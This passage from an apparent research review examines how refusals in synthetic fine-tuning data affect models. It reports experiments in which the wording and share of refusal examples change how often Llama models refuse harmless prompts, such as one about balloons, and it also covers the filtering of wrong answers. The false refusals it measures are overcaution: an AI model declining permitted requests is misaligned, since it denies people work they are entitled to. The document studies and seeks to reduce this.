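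The refusals in that study came from a dataset by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* had found that deliberately including safety examples as 3% of the training data, a few hundred in all, substantially improved a model's safety without making it much less helpful on standard tests. With too many such examples, models began to refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Since 3% was enough to change behaviour as intended, an auditor should not assume that stray refusals making up 3% of the data, as in the earlier example of 10,000 responses, would be harmless.

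### The wording of a refusal matters

*Refuse without Refusal* varied how the refusals were written and kept everything else the same. Every version of the training data had 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 deliberate refusals, again from the dataset by Bianchi and colleagues. In some versions the refusals contained a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and in others they contained only the reason. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous after training on each version.

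| Refusals in the training data | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then the reason | 39% | 41% |
| Reason, with the statement in the middle | 58% | 52% |
| Reason, then the statement | 60% | 54% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% |

No version of the model complied with more than 6% of plainly harmful requests, so the gains came with little loss of safety. In the researchers' example, a model trained on statements followed by reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained on reasons alone gave instructions.

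Repeated wording seems to be part of the problem. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the share of XSTest prompts the model answered fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share from 39% to 55%.

In another test, the researchers added the stock statement only to refusals of prompts containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "shoot". This affected only about 51 of the 1,280 rows, but the trained model then answered fewer harmless prompts containing that word. Across the five words they tried, the share it answered was about 11 percentage points lower, on average, than when they attached the statement to a different word. With only 50 test prompts per word, the drop for any one word is uncertain.

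The false-refusal rates in this study are not comparable with those of An and colleagues. Trained on a similar mixture of Alpaca examples and refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of the XSTest prompts in the earlier study and failed to answer 61% in this one. Much of the gap is probably because this study also counted partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures.

Phrase searches most easily find refusals that begin with a stock statement, and these did the most damage in this study. A phrase search with low recall may therefore still remove the worst refusals. The soft refusals it misses could teach the model to give vague answers, but none of these experiments tested that.

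### Stray refusals remain untested

None of these experiments used stray refusals at the rates that audits find, such as the 1.28% of OpenOrca that a model judge consistently labelled noncompliant. Deliberate refusals follow a rule, which a model can learn and then apply too broadly, but stray refusals often follow no rule. If a generator writes 99 complaint letters and refuses to write the hundredth, the 99 letters may prevent most of the damage, as the answered look-alikes did in the study by Jain and colleagues.

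Stray refusals might also be worse than safety refusals, because they are examples of declining reasonable requests rather than harmful ones. They can also cluster by topic, and if a generator refuses nearly every prompt about medication, the model may learn a rule from those refusals, as it did from the refusals of questions about current events.

A good test would use prompts for which the researchers had both an answer and a real refusal from a generator. They could train models on the same prompts with refusals in 0%, 0.3%, 1% and 3% of the rows. They could scatter the refusals at random in one version and concentrate them on a few topics in another. Each model would need several training runs.

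The researchers would need a test set of about 2,300 harmless prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false refusals from 1% to 2%. On XSTest, that rise would add only two or three refusals. The prompts should also be ordinary requests, such as writing a complaint letter, because a model may answer these even if it refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as ones about blowing up balloons.

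### Wrong answers and ignored instructions

Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, tested whether removing wrong answers helps. They had Llama 3.1 70B write database queries to answer English questions, then trained the much weaker Llama 2 7B on those queries. The correct answers were already known, so they could identify and discard the wrong queries.

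They compared verified and unverified data in two ways. In one comparison, both datasets had the same number of rows. In the other, they generated up to 100,000 rows and let the filter shrink the dataset. Neither comparison showed a significant gain from verification.

Chan and colleagues suggest two explanations. A weak model may learn something useful from a stronger model's wrong answers, since a faulty query can still have most of the right structure. Verification may also reduce variety. The generator failed on 10% of the questions, which were probably among the harder ones, and discarding its answers removed those questions from the training data. Equalising the number of rows does not restore this variety. Training another model on the same questions with the wrong queries corrected would help to tell these explanations apart.

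Other research has found gains from filtering. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) generated reasoning problems and kept only those on which a model's repeated attempts mostly reached the same answer. Filtering raised the average test score from 49.5% to 53.6% with one method of generating problems and from 53.0% to 55.1% with another, even though it left less data.

*DecIF* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on instruction adherence. It broke each instruction into separate requirements and removed responses that didn't meet them. Models trained on the filtered data did better on all four tests of instruction following, whether the training set had 10,000 or 30,000 rows.

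In two further experiments the benefit was smaller or less consistent. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) used a model judge to keep only revised responses that the judge rated above the originals. Training on 4,000 of these worked better than training on a random subset and about as well as training on the full dataset, which was more than twice as large. The filter therefore saved computing time but did not produce a better model. Choosing 8,000 rows for variety worked almost as well, scoring 42.4% compared with 42.6%.

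*FineInstructions* (2026) tested a judging step on much larger collections, of 23 billion and 300 billion tokens. With the smaller collection, judging raised the score on one general test from 30.1% to 31.7% but lowered it on a harder version from 20.2% to 19.2%. With the larger collection, neither score changed by more than 0.3 points. When a judge compared responses, the model trained on judged data won against the model trained without judging 46.5% of the time with the smaller collection and 61.4% with the larger.

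The results may differ because the filters removed different kinds of errors. Chan and colleagues verified answers only to questions that people had written or a model had rephrased, so the questions were mostly sound. *CoT-Self-Instruct* used a model to invent new problems, some of which were probably ambiguous or impossible to solve. A consistency filter can remove those as well as problems with wrong answers. If this explanation is right, filtering is most useful when a model writes the prompts as well as the answers.

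### How strict an audit should be

These results suggest being stricter about refusals than about occasional wrong answers. Jain and colleagues found that refusals began to spread when they made up about 0.4% of the data. Chan and colleagues found no clear difference after removing the answers to the 10% of questions that the generator got wrong. Each figure comes from a single setting, so neither is a general threshold.

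To rule out a refusal rate of 0.4%, an auditor would need to check about 750 randomly chosen rows and find no refusals. None of the five audits described earlier checked that many.

Discarding rows is often cheap. Banerjee and colleagues did not test whether filtering improved their synthetic data, but they published their costs. Generating about 214,500 conversations cost $15.56, so discarding roughly half of them wasted about $8. Having a model judge choose the better response in each remaining conversation cost $1,053, because it judged every pair 32 times. Judging each pair once would have cost about $33. If a model judge checked each row for refusals, most of the money would likewise go on repeated judgments rather than on replacing discarded rows.

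How many rows a developer can safely discard depends on the size of the dataset. In one series of experiments by Chan and colleagues, increasing the dataset from 1,000 rows to 10,000 raised the trained model's accuracy from 46% to 63%, but increasing it to 100,000 brought no further gain. A developer with 100,000 similar rows could discard half of them and probably lose very little accuracy. If the dataset had only 1,000 rows, discarding half could reduce accuracy by more than removing the poor responses improved it.

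Filtering row by row also cannot fix some data. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on human preferences inferred from Reddit scores. They restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and used one pair per post. The trained models still did worse than the base models. The researchers suspect that the scores were a poor guide to helpfulness.

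A strict refusal filter can wrongly flag good answers to prompts that sound dangerous, as a phrase search did with cybersecurity answers in the study by Campbell and colleagues. Examples of this kind reduced false refusals in the experiments with answered look-alikes, so deleting every flagged row could make the trained model refuse more, even as the dataset's measured refusal rate falls.

When a search flags only a few hundred rows, people can read them all, keep those flagged by mistake, and write or generate proper answers to the prompts that the generator refused. The new answers show the model how to handle such prompts, though someone needs to check that none of them is another refusal.
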